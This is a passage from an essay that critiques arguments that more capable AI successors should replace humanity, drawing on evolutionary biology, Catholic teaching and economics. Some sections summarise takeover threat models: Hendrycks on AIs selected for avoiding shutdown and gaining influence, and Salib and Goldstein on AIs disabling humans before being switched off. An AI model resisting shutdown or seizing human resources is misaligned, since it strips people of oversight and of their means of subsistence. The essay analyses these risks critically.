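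That growth did occur in our lineage, but evolution will not necessarily continue it. Selection favours a larger brain only when the reproductive benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the human brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. In other circumstances, selection would favour a smaller one. Jenkins also chooses a measure that guarantees his conclusion, because if being human means being able to reason, any cleverer descendant is more human by definition. A zoologist could similarly rank the ancestors of elephants by trunk length and predict that future elephants will be more fully elephants.

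Jenkins's scheme also clashes with his defence of equality. To avoid ranking living people by intelligence, he says that the human genome makes everyone equally human. But someone who attached a digital extension to their cortex would still have the same genome, and so would be no more human than before by that standard. Jenkins wants Christians to take transhumanism seriously, but he does not argue for replacing humanity, and he concludes that technology must remain subordinate to the dignity of all persons.

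Biologists disagree about whether life as a whole tends to become more complex. The most complex organisms today are far more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained this without assuming a general tendency towards complexity. He argued that life began close to the lower limit of complexity, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium could live on its own. Random change could therefore go far only towards greater complexity, and the record for complexity would keep rising even if each lineage were as likely to become simpler as more complex. Bacteria have remained extremely common throughout.

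Another palaeontologist, Daniel McShea, worked out ways to distinguish this passive spreading from a real drive toward complexity. One is to compare descendants with their ancestors and see whether increases in complexity outnumber decreases. When McShea did this for the backbones of several groups of mammals, he found no bias toward increases. Complexity has also clearly declined in many lineages, including cave fish that have lost their eyes and tapeworms that have lost their guts.

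On the other side, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris stresses how often unrelated lineages evolve similar solutions. Apes, dolphins and crows evolved considerable intelligence separately, and he thinks that something like human intelligence was bound to appear eventually. He may be right that evolution tends to produce intelligence, but we can infer little from that tendency about the future of any particular lineage. Nor does it require less capable species to disappear, and pigeons remain abundant alongside the more intelligent crows.

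An advocate of successors might reply that natural selection is now irrelevant, because technology does have a direction. Engineers try to make machines more capable, and they succeed. This is a much better argument, but it is no longer an appeal to nature. Technology moves towards greater capability because people want capability and pay for it, and they could decide to want something else. Sutton's sequence of dust, stars, living planets and designed entities lists things in the order they appeared, and designed entities are on it only because human beings chose to design things.

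### Is a later stage a better one?

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring in a given environment, regardless of merit. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's ally and Julian's grandfather, made this point in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), saying that if the climate cooled enough, the "fittest" organisms might be lichens and microscopic algae. Nobody admires a tapeworm for being extremely well adapted to its life.

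Even if evolution did reliably produce greater intelligence, it would not follow that people ought to help it along. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. An advocate needs a further premise about value to get from the history of life to a duty.

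One premise that could link evolutionary history to the claim that humanity should give way is that whatever evolution tends to produce is good. Anyone who believed this would have to welcome bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. A more serious premise is that greater intelligence or consciousness is good in itself, and worth having even if it means losing the beings who exist now. Many intelligent people hold some version of this view, but it would be just as plausible if evolution had run in the opposite direction, so the history of life does not support it. Coming later cannot make a stage valuable either, because the successors would be earlier than whatever came after them.

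The advocate's best reply is that we are glad the world did not stop at *Homo erectus*, so in fairness we may owe our successors the same chance. But being glad of an outcome does not commit anyone to approving of how it came about. Many people exist only because a war brought their grandparents together, and they can be glad to be alive without thinking that the war was good or that anyone had a duty to fight it. *Homo erectus* also did not decide to make way for us, so its disappearance is not a precedent for deciding to make way for our successors.

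Evolutionary history weakens one defence of humanity, that human beings deserve protection because they are the final product of nature or because nothing could ever be more capable. If their claim to protection rested on those reasons, the fossil record and more capable machines would both undermine it.

People have also applied the ladder to one another. Slattery (2024), in *The Extent and Impact of Racism and Eugenics*, traces eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by controlling who has children, to older ideas including a supposedly scientific ranking of human races and the belief that European culture was the most advanced. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, interpreted natural selection to mean that humanity could deliberately advance towards perfection, and he coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. The first American sterilisation laws followed in 1907. The biology was bad, but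 even a real difference in ability would not have entitled anyone to sterilise the less able. AI successionists need not share these prejudices, but they face the same question of why a higher place on a scale of development should give anyone a stronger claim to the future.

### The Catholic reading of the same history

The Catholic Church answers the argument without denying evolution. In the encyclical *Humani Generis*, Pius XII (1950) objected to people who used evolution to explain "the origin of all things" and concluded that nothing is absolute or unchanging. But he allowed experts to investigate whether the human body came from earlier living matter, provided they weighed the evidence on both sides and were prepared to submit to the Church's judgement. Catholics still had to hold that God creates souls directly.

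Pius allowed much less freedom over polygenism, the idea that humanity descends from many first parents rather than one couple. He could not see how to reconcile it with original sin, which according to Catholic teaching began with Adam's sin and passes to everyone by descent. *Humani Generis & Evolution* (2023) uses the Vatican's archives to describe how the encyclical was drafted. The drafters did not dispute its openness about the body's evolution, but they disagreed about how definitively to reject polygenism, and the pope had to settle the matter.

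This is the part of the encyclical that evidence could most easily contradict. Geneticists infer from the genetic variation among living people that our ancestors numbered in the thousands throughout the history of *Homo sapiens*, and never just two. Some Catholic thinkers reply that Adam and Eve could have been the first two members of a larger population to receive rational souls, and that their descendants could then have interbred with the rest until everyone alive was descended from them. This is genealogically possible, but it protects the doctrine from genetic evidence by making it untestable, since nobody could tell from bones or DNA which members of the population had souls.

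By 1996 the evidence for evolution was much stronger. In *Truth Cannot Contradict Truth*, a message to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, John Paul II (1996) called the theory "more than a hypothesis". He was impressed that researchers in different fields had reached it independently. He added that there are several theories of evolution, because people disagree about its mechanism and interpret it through different philosophies. He rejected any version in which the human spirit emerges from living matter or is a mere by-product of it. He said that human beings represent an "ontological leap", a difference in the kind of being and not just in the degree of ability.

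John Paul's most relevant sentence for the debate about successors comes slightly earlier, where he says that a human individual "cannot be subordinated as a pure means or a pure instrument" to the species or to society. If he is right, then even if humanity is a stage on the way to something else, the people living in that stage must not be used merely as a means to the next one. The International Theological Commission repeated the point in 2026, together with the claim that the evolution of matter cannot fully explain human beings.

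Scientists can test much of this account. They can establish when the human body took its present form, which species it evolved from and how large the ancestral population was. They can also look for what John Paul called "very valuable signs" of what is distinctively human, such as burials, ornaments and pictures. Archaeologists have found that these signs appeared piecemeal over a very long period and that Neanderthals buried some of their dead, so the record does not look much like a single leap.

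John Paul held that observation cannot detect "the moment of transition to the spiritual", so his claim that there was a leap does not imply that fossils should show one. He left self-awareness, conscience and freedom to philosophy, and their ultimate meaning to theology. Palaeontologists can therefore neither confirm nor refute the leap, and a Catholic who believes in it needs other reasons. Advocates of successors are in much the same position with their claim that the next stage will be higher in value.

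### Teilhard de Chardin and the Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who worked on the Peking Man fossils, believed that evolution had a direction. In 1925, after a paper he wrote on original sin reached Rome, he lost his lectureship at a Catholic institute in Paris. He lived mainly in China for the next two decades. His most important theological works were published only after his death, according to *Teilhard, Original Sin, and the Six Propositions*.

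Birx (2015), in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, identifies four main ideas in Teilhard's system: a spirit that pervades everything, a law of complexity and consciousness, critical thresholds, and the Omega Point. Teilhard thought that all matter has an inner side, so even an atom has a rudiment of mind. In his view, consciousness increases as things acquire more parts and more connections between them. At certain thresholds something new appears, as when life began and when human beings started to reflect on themselves. He saw communication and technology joining human minds into what he called the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth. He expected the process to end at the Omega Point, where all consciousness converges on a personal centre of love, which he identified with Christ.

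Teilhard's account has serious weaknesses as science. Nobody has a way to detect consciousness in an atom. He also treated the path of one lineage as the direction of evolution as a whole, calling man "the arrow pointing the way to the final unification of the world". Every living species is at the tip of its own evolutionary branch, and other lineages, including the tapeworm's, are as old as ours.

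Transhumanists have nevertheless found much to use in Teilhard. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, says he was almost certainly the first to discuss an acceleration of technology towards superintelligence. Steinhart traces a line from Teilhard through the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler to Moravec. He also finds a weaker form of the theory in the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that evolution moves towards our idea of God without ever reaching it. Steinhart says many transhumanists use Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from.

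Steinhart tries to rescue Teilhard's law of complexity and consciousness by replacing consciousness with computation. He defines one computer as more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but the other cannot simulate it. This is far more precise than anything in Teilhard, but it stops ranking machines fairly early, because any two general-purpose computers can simulate each other with enough time and memory. Beyond that level, they differ only in size and speed. The substitution also removes what was supposed to make the Omega Point good, since computing power could grow without limit in a universe where nobody felt or loved anything.

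The theologian Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister, objects to this use of Teilhard. In a passage quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, she says that he wanted to deepen the whole process of life, not to escape biological limits through technology. She has since used Teilhard to criticize Pope Leo, who asks people in his May 2026 encyclical to remain profoundly human. In the Center for Christogenesis' *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, and in a shorter version for the National Catholic Reporter, Delio replies that Teilhard would say "become" instead of "remain". She thinks that Leo treats the human person as a finished essence to be guarded, although humans are themselves "what an earlier form became when it surpassed itself".

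That last phrase again treats evolution as a ladder. Earlier species did not surpass themselves. Some of their populations changed, others died out, and none was trying to become human. Delio is also a little unfair to Leo, who does say that people are called to go beyond themselves, though through God's grace. Their real disagreement is about how God acts. She thinks that Leo's God acts on people from outside, whereas for Teilhard grace works within evolution and gives it direction.

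Delio does not think the direction is guaranteed. She notes that Teilhard feared the joining of minds could produce totalitarianism if it had no centre of love. This makes his hope more credible, but it also means growing complexity is not enough. People would have to judge each new form of union by whether it was loving, and get that standard from somewhere other than the trend.

The Church has been wary of Teilhard. In 1962 the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, warned bishops, seminary rectors and university presidents to protect people, especially the young, from the dangers of his books. *Monitum on the Writings of Fr. Teilhard de Chardin, SJ* (1962) did not judge the science, but said the books contained ambiguities and "even serious errors" in doctrine, which it did not specify. In 1981 the Vatican's press office denied reports that a friendly letter for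 Teilhard's centenary had revised this judgement. More recent popes have been warmer. A comment under Delio's essay at the Center for Christogenesis quotes a March 2025 message in which Pope Francis called Teilhard's attempt at dialogue with the sciences "partial and unfinished, but daring and inspiring". This praise for the attempt falls well short of approving Teilhard's system.

Unlike Moravec, who expected humans to give way to their machines, Teilhard did not envision humanity's replacement. He believed that humans themselves would be drawn into the final union, and that it would make each of them more fully a person. He also identified the Omega Point with Christ, who he believed already exists and is drawing the world to himself, so engineers could not build it. A machine that outdid people at every task would bring that union no closer unless it somehow increased love. But this reassurance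 depends on Christ. A purely computational version of the theory leaves him out, and nothing in it ensures that any particular person will survive the merger.

It also matters who gets to take part in the transition. Slattery searched about 247 of Teilhard's texts, some 1.5 million words, and found that Teilhard held colonial racist views throughout his life and was firmly committed to eugenics from the late 1930s until his death. In 1916 Teilhard wrote that cosmic development works by allowing "a chosen elite" to emerge. He meant humanity as a whole, but Slattery finds that he soon narrowed the elite to part of humanity. In a 1918 letter Teilhard called the mass of humanity "profoundly inferior and repulsive", while also hoping to open the elite to as many people as possible.

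The theologian John Haught had dismissed an earlier version of Slattery's case as resting on eight stray, speculative quotations, and Joshua Canzona had argued that the racist ideas were too minor to affect all of Teilhard's work. The larger search answers Haught's complaint about the sample. It does not show that convergence requires eugenics, and Slattery still finds depth in Teilhard's work. But if only an elite converges, everyone else is left behind, which for them would be hard to distinguish from being replaced. Lambert (2020), in *Teilhard de Chardin et le « transhumain »*, also finds a contradiction in Teilhard's view of human evolution, and looks for the remedy in Teilhard's own ethics of fraternity and charity. That ethics would give the weakest people a place in the union whatever their abilities, which no ranking by evolutionary progress could do.

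## Biological and economic models of a struggle for resources

Moravec's *Robot* contains the best-known argument that humans would lose a contest for resources with more capable beings. It reached a much larger audience when Bill Joy quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article in Wired magazine. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called it "a textbook dystopia".

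Moravec begins with biology, writing that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". By his account, for example, South America's mammals were marsupials (mammals that bear undeveloped young, which most species carry in a pouch) until a land bridge rose at Panama and placental mammals, which develop for longer in the womb, came from the north. The placental mammals had slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials.

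He then applies the lesson to markets. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would drive their prices "beyond human reach". People who could not afford the necessities of life would die out, even if no robot wished them harm.

Moravec's argument depends on the market being completely free. Because real markets are not, he expected taxes to keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". In a 1995 interview, kept in Elon University's database of predictions, he stressed that people would adopt robots by choice, one purchase at a time. But buyers' free choices can still combine to produce a land price that none of them wanted.

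### When the mammals of two continents met

Palaeontologists call Moravec's example the Great American Biotic Interchange. He is right that many native South American mammals died out and that immigrants from the north did well, but he is wrong about how long it took. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) collects 325 records of animals and plants crossing between the continents. The earliest dates from 23 million years ago, and crossings became continuous about 15 million years ago, long before the land bridge was complete.

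The figure of 23 million years is uncertain. When a study named only a geological epoch, the reviewers entered the dates of its beginning and end, and the Miocene began 23 million years ago. Other palaeontologists start the mammal exchange about 10 million years ago, but on either date it lasted for millions of years.

Moravec also misidentifies the animals that lost. South America's native hoofed animals were placental mammals rather than pouched deer. Its sloths, armadillos and giant rodents were placental too, so an inferior marsupial design cannot explain what happened to any of these animals. Some marsupials also survived, and more than a hundred species of opossum live in the Americas today, one of them as far north as Canada.

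*Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) is the best statistical study of the losses. It uses about 20,000 fossil finds to test four explanations for why northern mammals became so much more successful in the south than southern mammals did in the north. The explanations are that northern mammals crossed at a higher rate, that they produced more new genera (groups of closely related species) after arriving, that the southern natives died out faster, and that the north had more genera to send.

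Carrillo and colleagues found that mammals crossed between North and South America at about the same rate in both directions, and that immigrants were not significantly better at producing new genera in the south. But native genera died out faster in South America, which lost 52% of them between the late Miocene and the Pliocene (5.3 to 2.6 million years ago), while North America lost 25% of its own. The number of immigrant genera in South America quadrupled only in the following epoch, after the steepest native decline.

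Superior competitors might still have caused those extinctions, and the meat-eaters are the best test of this idea. South America's native mammalian predators were the sparassodonts, close relatives of the marsupials, including the sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus*. In *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*, Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2011) reasoned that if placental carnivores had outcompeted the sparassodonts, rivals of similar size and diet must have lived at the same time. They estimated each species' weight and diet from its teeth.

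The sparassodonts, the native predators, vanished before their closest northern counterparts arrived. Their decline began at about the time the first placental carnivores appeared, some six or seven million years ago, which seems to fit Moravec's account. But those newcomers were small omnivores related to raccoons, whereas about nine in ten sparassodont species lived almost entirely on meat. The first small northern meat-eater appears in the record about 0.8 million years after the last small sparassodont, and the sabre-toothed cat *Smilodon* appears between 1.2 and 2 million years after *Thylacosmilus* was last seen.

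Prevosti and colleagues consider this gap in the fossils real, rather than a result of missing finds, because collectors have searched the relevant Argentine rocks for over a century. They acknowledge, however, that periods with more fossil sites also yield more species. Two later studies also found evidence against competition. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, found that the diversity of placental carnivores had no effect on how quickly sparassodont species appeared or died out. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which the sabre-toothed species lived and concluded that *Thylacosmilus* and *Smilodon* probably never met. They had at most a dozen fossils of each species from the crucial period, so their result is weak evidence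 by itself.

The loss of the hoofed animals is harder to explain. Carrillo and colleagues hypothesize that northern predators killed native animals that had not evolved alongside them. The climate of southern South America was also becoming cooler and drier. In the Pampas, more than half of the species disappear from the fossil record about 3.3 million years ago, just above a rock layer left by a meteorite impact. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo says that parasites or diseases might also have played a part, and that the old story that southern mammals were less competitive is oversimplified. Most of the fossils come from the far south, so nobody knows whether the tropics lost as many species.

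Moravec's example therefore gives little support to his general rule, but there are better examples. Cats and foxes brought to Australia have harmed native marsupial predators, whose numbers recovered where people removed the cats and foxes. Moravec also mentions the countless species that humans have affected, which is much stronger evidence than the evidence from Panama. People have destroyed many species by taking their land, usually without any ill will towards them.

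### Sharing a resource

Ecologists have a more exact version of the rule. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgii Gause grew single-celled organisms called *Paramecium* in test tubes. When he put together two species that ate the same bacteria in the same way, one always died out. When he paired one of these with a species that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived.

The Lotka–Volterra equations describe such contests. For two species with populations N₁ and N₂, the growth of the first is

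dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

Here r₁ is the first species' growth rate when it has plenty of room, and K₁ is the largest population its surroundings could support if it were alone. α measures how much one member of the second species crowds the first, compared with one more member of the first. The second species has a matching equation, with K₂ and β in the same roles. Both species survive indefinitely if α < K₁/K₂ and β < K₂/K₁, which means that each limits its own growth more than the other's.

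A species can therefore be inferior in most respects and still survive, if it does not depend too heavily on what its rival takes. Humans and machines need partly different things, since machines run on electricity rather than food and could work in deserts or in orbit. But solar farms and wheat fields compete for the same land, and the number of machines also matters. If the world could support a million machines for every person it could support, people would be safe only if each additional machine crowded them less than a millionth as much as each additional person does.

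In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that natural selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates depending on those traits. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and keep those that perform best. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI may beat those that hesitate. Hendrycks concluded that AIs good at gaining influence or avoiding shutdown could spread even if nobody wanted them to.

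Selection can also produce tameness. Dog breeders chose friendly, obedient animals, and AI developers also try to choose obedient systems. Hendrycks answers that competition narrows the developers' choice, because a company that insists on a safer but slower product loses customers to one that does not. This is convincing where nothing restrains the competitors, but a law that binds all of them would change which systems succeed. His argument therefore depends on much the same condition as Moravec's.

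### What comparative advantage guarantees

The principle of comparative advantage is economists' standard reply to the fear that better workers leave nothing for worse ones to do. David Ricardo explained in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in whatever it gives up least to produce.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 chips or do 100 repairs, while a person can make 1 chip or do 5 repairs. The machine is far better at both, but each repair it does means 1 fewer chip, while each repair the person does means only a fifth of a chip fewer. The machine's owner and the person therefore both gain if the owner buys repairs from the person for between a fifth of a chip and 1 chip each. By doing 5 repairs an hour, the person can earn up to 5 chips instead of making 1.

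Now suppose that machines could produce 8 chips an hour with the land and energy that keep this person alive. Machine owners competing for them will bid up to 8 chips an hour, and the person can bid at most 5. The wage is positive, and trade has raised it to as much as five times what the person could produce unaided, but it is below subsistence.

A person who already owns the land can still live. The table shows what three people have left after paying for subsistence, assuming the highest possible wage and counting land at the rent machine owners would pay for it.

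| Share of the necessary land owned | Value of that land, chips per hour | Wage | Cost of subsistence | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Half | 4 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| All | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

All three are equally skilled and do the same work, and the machines outperform each of them by the same margin. Anyone who owns at least three-eighths of the land they need will survive. Comparative advantage guarantees only that trading leaves a person at least as well off as not trading, given the same possessions. It does not guarantee that those possessions are enough to live on, or that necessities will stay affordable.

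Better machines would make matters worse for people without land. If machines became twice as fast at both tasks, a repair would still cost 1 chip, so the highest wage would still be 5. But the land might yield 16 chips an hour in machine use, and a person would have to own eleven-sixteenths of it to survive. Better farming could help. If it halved the land each person needs, subsistence at the original prices would cost 4 chips, which the wage would cover. So for people who own nothing, survival depends on whether the amount of resources a person needs falls faster than the value of those resources to machines rises.

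Something like this has already happened to horses. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, and presumably they would have been worth using at some price, but that price would not have covered their feed, and they had no property or votes with which to secure it another way.

The example leaves out an advantage people have over machines, which is that some customers want a human nurse, priest or chess opponent and wouldn't accept a better machine instead. But those customers need an income too, and if wages are low everywhere, it has to come from something they own or from the state.

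### Three economic models

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), the economist Anton Korinek describes humans and machines in the same terms. Both use resources (food and housing for humans, energy and spare parts for machines), supply services to the economy, behave in some definite way, and grow or shrink in number according to some rule.

Because of this symmetry, an economy could in principle grow without any human buyers, since machines that need energy, parts and more machines also create demand. This undermines the common reassurance that an automated economy would collapse because nobody would have the wages to buy its products. Korinek's framework also allows for the outcome Moravec feared. If people and machines need something in fixed supply, and machines are better at turning it into growth, a growing number of machines will raise its price and leave less for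 people. This assumes that the returns go into building more machines, that most people own little of the scarce resource, and that nobody redistributes the gains. In work with Joseph Stiglitz, Korinek has argued that redistribution could in principle leave everyone better off.

Matthew Barnett used more conventional economics in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. He assumed that AI could do any work that people do, and that developers could add AI workers faster than the economy adds the other things workers need, such as land, factories and equipment. Each additional worker is then worth less, and human workers have to accept the same falling wage.

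A textbook formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose total output is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where A is the level of technology, K is capital and land, and L is all labour, human or artificial. The wage is then proportional to A × (K/L)^(1/3). If AI multiplied the supply of labour by a thousand and nothing else changed, wages would fall to a tenth of their old level. A would have to rise tenfold to offset this. Barnett accepts that invention and investment would push wages up, and he considers a fall below subsistence a serious possibility but not a certainty. He adds that people with low wages need not be poor if they can live on investments or state benefits.

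In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less alarming conclusion about wages. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it does not. Eventually computers do all the bottleneck work, although people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. In the example above, a machine could do the person's 5 repairs in three minutes, so an hour of human work is worth three minutes of machine time.

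Restrepo also finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero, though wages need not. If output grows from 100 chips to a billion while a worker still earns 5 chips, the worker's share becomes negligible but the worker can buy as much as before. The paper's title refers to growth, which would barely slow if everybody stopped working.

The more pessimistic results depend on people and machines competing for something scarce. Restrepo's model has no fixed stock of land that must either feed workers or power computers. If energy and land stay plentiful, the wage it predicts might be enough to live on. Korinek's framework and Barnett's argument become more relevant as these resources grow scarce. The Earth receives roughly eight thousand times as much energy from the Sun as humanity uses, but an industry that started at humanity's current energy use and doubled every year would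 need all of it after about 13 years. Growth that fast may be impossible. None of these economists could test their conclusions on an economy in which machines do everything, and the conclusions follow from assumptions that might be false.

Some forecasters expect ownership to replace work as people's source of income. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes a school of thought that expects AI to replace human workers without ending civilisation. Even those in this school who foresee almost complete automation think humans will still take part in the economy, if only "as capital holders and consumers". On this view, people who own land or shares might live extremely well, but anyone without them would be in serious trouble.

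### Who would protect the owners?

Landowners can live on their land only as long as others respect their property rights. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors examined this problem in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments, markets and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they need people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, work and soldiers has a practical reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI supplied the revenue, the work and the army, that reason would weaken.

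This can happen without any machine rebelling. Each company or ministry replaces people where AI does the job better, and those that hold back fall behind. The losses also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the law, and citizens who have lost economic power find it harder to resist. According to the paper, people could lose their influence over society for good, and possibly their lives.

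Joy quotes an earlier version of this worry from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski thought people might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off "would amount to suicide". He also described a future in which a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs everyone else. Machine owners would then compete with the rest of humanity for resources, and this could end badly for most people even if the machines had no goals of their own.

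*Gradual Disempowerment* probably underestimates how often people protect those they do not need. Many countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too disabled to work, and few citizens regard them as a bad investment. But pensioners and their children vote, and workers fund this spending from earnings that full automation would remove. Welfare states show that people will support those who produce nothing, but no welfare state has had to support nearly everyone at once.

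The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care more about whether robots obey a shared law than about whether they have human values. He reasoned that robots would need property rights to deal with one another, and might hesitate to weaken those rights by robbing humans. This is a real incentive, but powerful groups have often respected property among themselves while taking it from outsiders. European settlers in the Americas had elaborate land laws, and used some of them to dispossess the people who already lived there.

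### Would successors leave a small share?

Some people hope that successors would spare humanity because doing so would require so few resources. The Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving the Earth's share to humans. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued along these lines that a successor with only slight kindness might let people live.

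Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, rejected the hope that it would spare Earth because the planet receives so little of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he compared Earth's share of sunlight with the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he put at $170 billion. That fraction is about $77. Arnault would not miss the money, but he will not send it to a stranger who asks for it. Even a small gift has an alternative use, and the giver has to want to give it. Yudkowsky also denied that comparative advantage would protect humans, since it did not stop people from slaughtering horses for glue.

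He is right that even a small sacrifice needs a motive. The comparison with Arnault is less decisive, because very rich people do give away large sums, and most people would give up $77 to save a life in front of them. Humans have also set aside about a sixth of the world's land for nature, even while driving other species to extinction. The important question is whether successors would care about humans at all, which does not depend on the size of the Sun.

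Timing also weakens the hopeful argument. The Earth is a tiny part of the solar system's resources, but successors would probably start out here. Until they could work easily in space, the Earth would be nearly all they had, so they would have to give up a great deal to spare it just when they were deciding whether to do so.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein look for an arrangement that does not depend on kindness. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they imagine humans and powerful AIs with different goals, each able to harm the other. Humans might switch the AIs off, and the AIs might try to disable humans first. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by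 attacking whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would get from peace.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then both profit from trade as long as they remained at peace. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 5, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare promise not to delete AIs would do less good, because the AIs might not believe it and it would create nothing for the two sides to share.

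Even with the new numbers, a side that expects an attack does better to attack, so fear alone could start a war. Small, repeated bargains might build the necessary trust. But the argument also works only if humans have enough to offer, and in the example of chips and repairs they may have far too little. Suppose the person owns their land and earns 3 chips an hour for repairs worth 5 to the machine's owner. The machine's owner gains 2 chips an hour from the trade, but would give up those 2 and gain 8 by seizing the land. Peace would then be worthwhile only if fighting, punishment or lost trust took at least 6 chips an hour from the machine's owner.

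Rights for AIs may therefore be most useful early on, while humans can still impose such costs and have plenty to sell. But an AI that can own property could buy up the land that people need. A law could limit such purchases only if humans were powerful enough to enforce it.

### The Catholic answer: goods meant for everyone

The Second Vatican Council affirmed the universal destination of goods in *Gaudium et Spes* (1965). The Church defends private property as a good way of looking after things, but John Paul II wrote in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that the right to own is subordinate to everyone's right to use the goods of creation. Thomas Aquinas concluded in the thirteenth century that a person in urgent and obvious need who takes what they need from someone else's property does not commit theft.

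In the worked example, then, the person who owns nothing and earns 5 chips an hour still has a rightful claim to a subsistence that costs 8. The machine owner's ability to outbid them does not cancel that claim. The missing 3 chips are a small part of the 100 that one machine makes in an hour. Moravec thought taxes could provide similar support, but he treated it as a temporary arrangement on the way to human extinction, whereas the Church holds that the hungry person has a right to it.

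The Church has also favoured spreading ownership. Noema's *Pope Leo* connects the universal destination of goods in the new encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, with Leo XIII's wish in *Rerum Novarum* (1891) that as many people as possible should become owners. This advice fits the example well, since anyone with three-eighths of the necessary land could survive on the wage. The advice would need renewing as machines improved, because the share of land needed for survival would rise.

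Catholics disagree about how much the encyclical can settle. InfoVaticana's *Markets, mercy, and true prudence* (2026) accepts its moral concern but objects to its calls for redistributive taxes and closer regulation of AI. Following the historian Thomas Woods, the article argues that the Church speaks with authority on moral principles, while technical economics is a matter of evidence and reason. This is a fair point, because a pope has no special insight into economic questions such as whether a tax, a public dividend or wider share ownership would keep people above subsistence. But the objection doesn't challenge the moral principle, which rules out letting people starve because machines could make better use of their fields.

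A critic in Catholic Stand complains that Leo XIV defends the worker's place in the economy without imagining an economy that no longer needs most human labour. The encyclical's main economic discussion, which the Acton Institute locates in paragraphs 148 to 164, does deal largely with employment and the harm of losing it. Protecting jobs would not help much if every job paid less than subsistence. The universal destination of goods suits that situation better, because it gives people a claim on the earth's goods whether or not anyone wants to hire them.

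Paragraph 110 of the encyclical extends the reply from wealth to power by denying that technical power confers a right to govern. Sutton predicted that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. Even if he is right, it does not follow that they would be entitled to either. If a strong man takes a weaker man's house, the house still belongs to the weaker man. Many people with no religious belief would agree, so this part of the reply does not depend on Catholic premises.

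An advocate of successors could ask why the goods of the earth should be meant only for human beings. If machines had needs that mattered morally, they might deserve a share too. Humans could still keep a right to subsistence, since giving successors a share does not mean giving them everything. But if there were trillions of digital minds with such needs, the earth might not support them all, and the principle in its traditional form does not explain how to choose between them and humans.

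The principle also does not ensure that anyone will obey it. Although winning a contest gives no right to the prize, those who have that right can still lose, and nothing in Catholic teaching shows that humans would win. If successors took the land anyway, they would be doing wrong, but people would still lose their means of subsistence. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has reason to write it into law and spread ownership while humans still have the power to enforce both.

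## Moral arguments that more capable successors would be worth more

Winning a contest for resources would show only that successors were stronger. Someone who welcomes their victory also has to show that their existence would be worth at least as much as ours, and many advocates think it would be worth more. Philosophers have argued for this without relying on evolution or religion, by appealing to total welfare, the injustice of favouring one's own species, the way parents regard their children, and the authority of the wise.

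### More welfare from the same resources

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers may one day be able to build such beings. They give them the politer name "super-beneficiaries", meaning beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The argument for preferring them to humans runs as follows:

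1. Welfare is equally valuable whoever has it.
2. One world is better than another if it contains more welfare in total.
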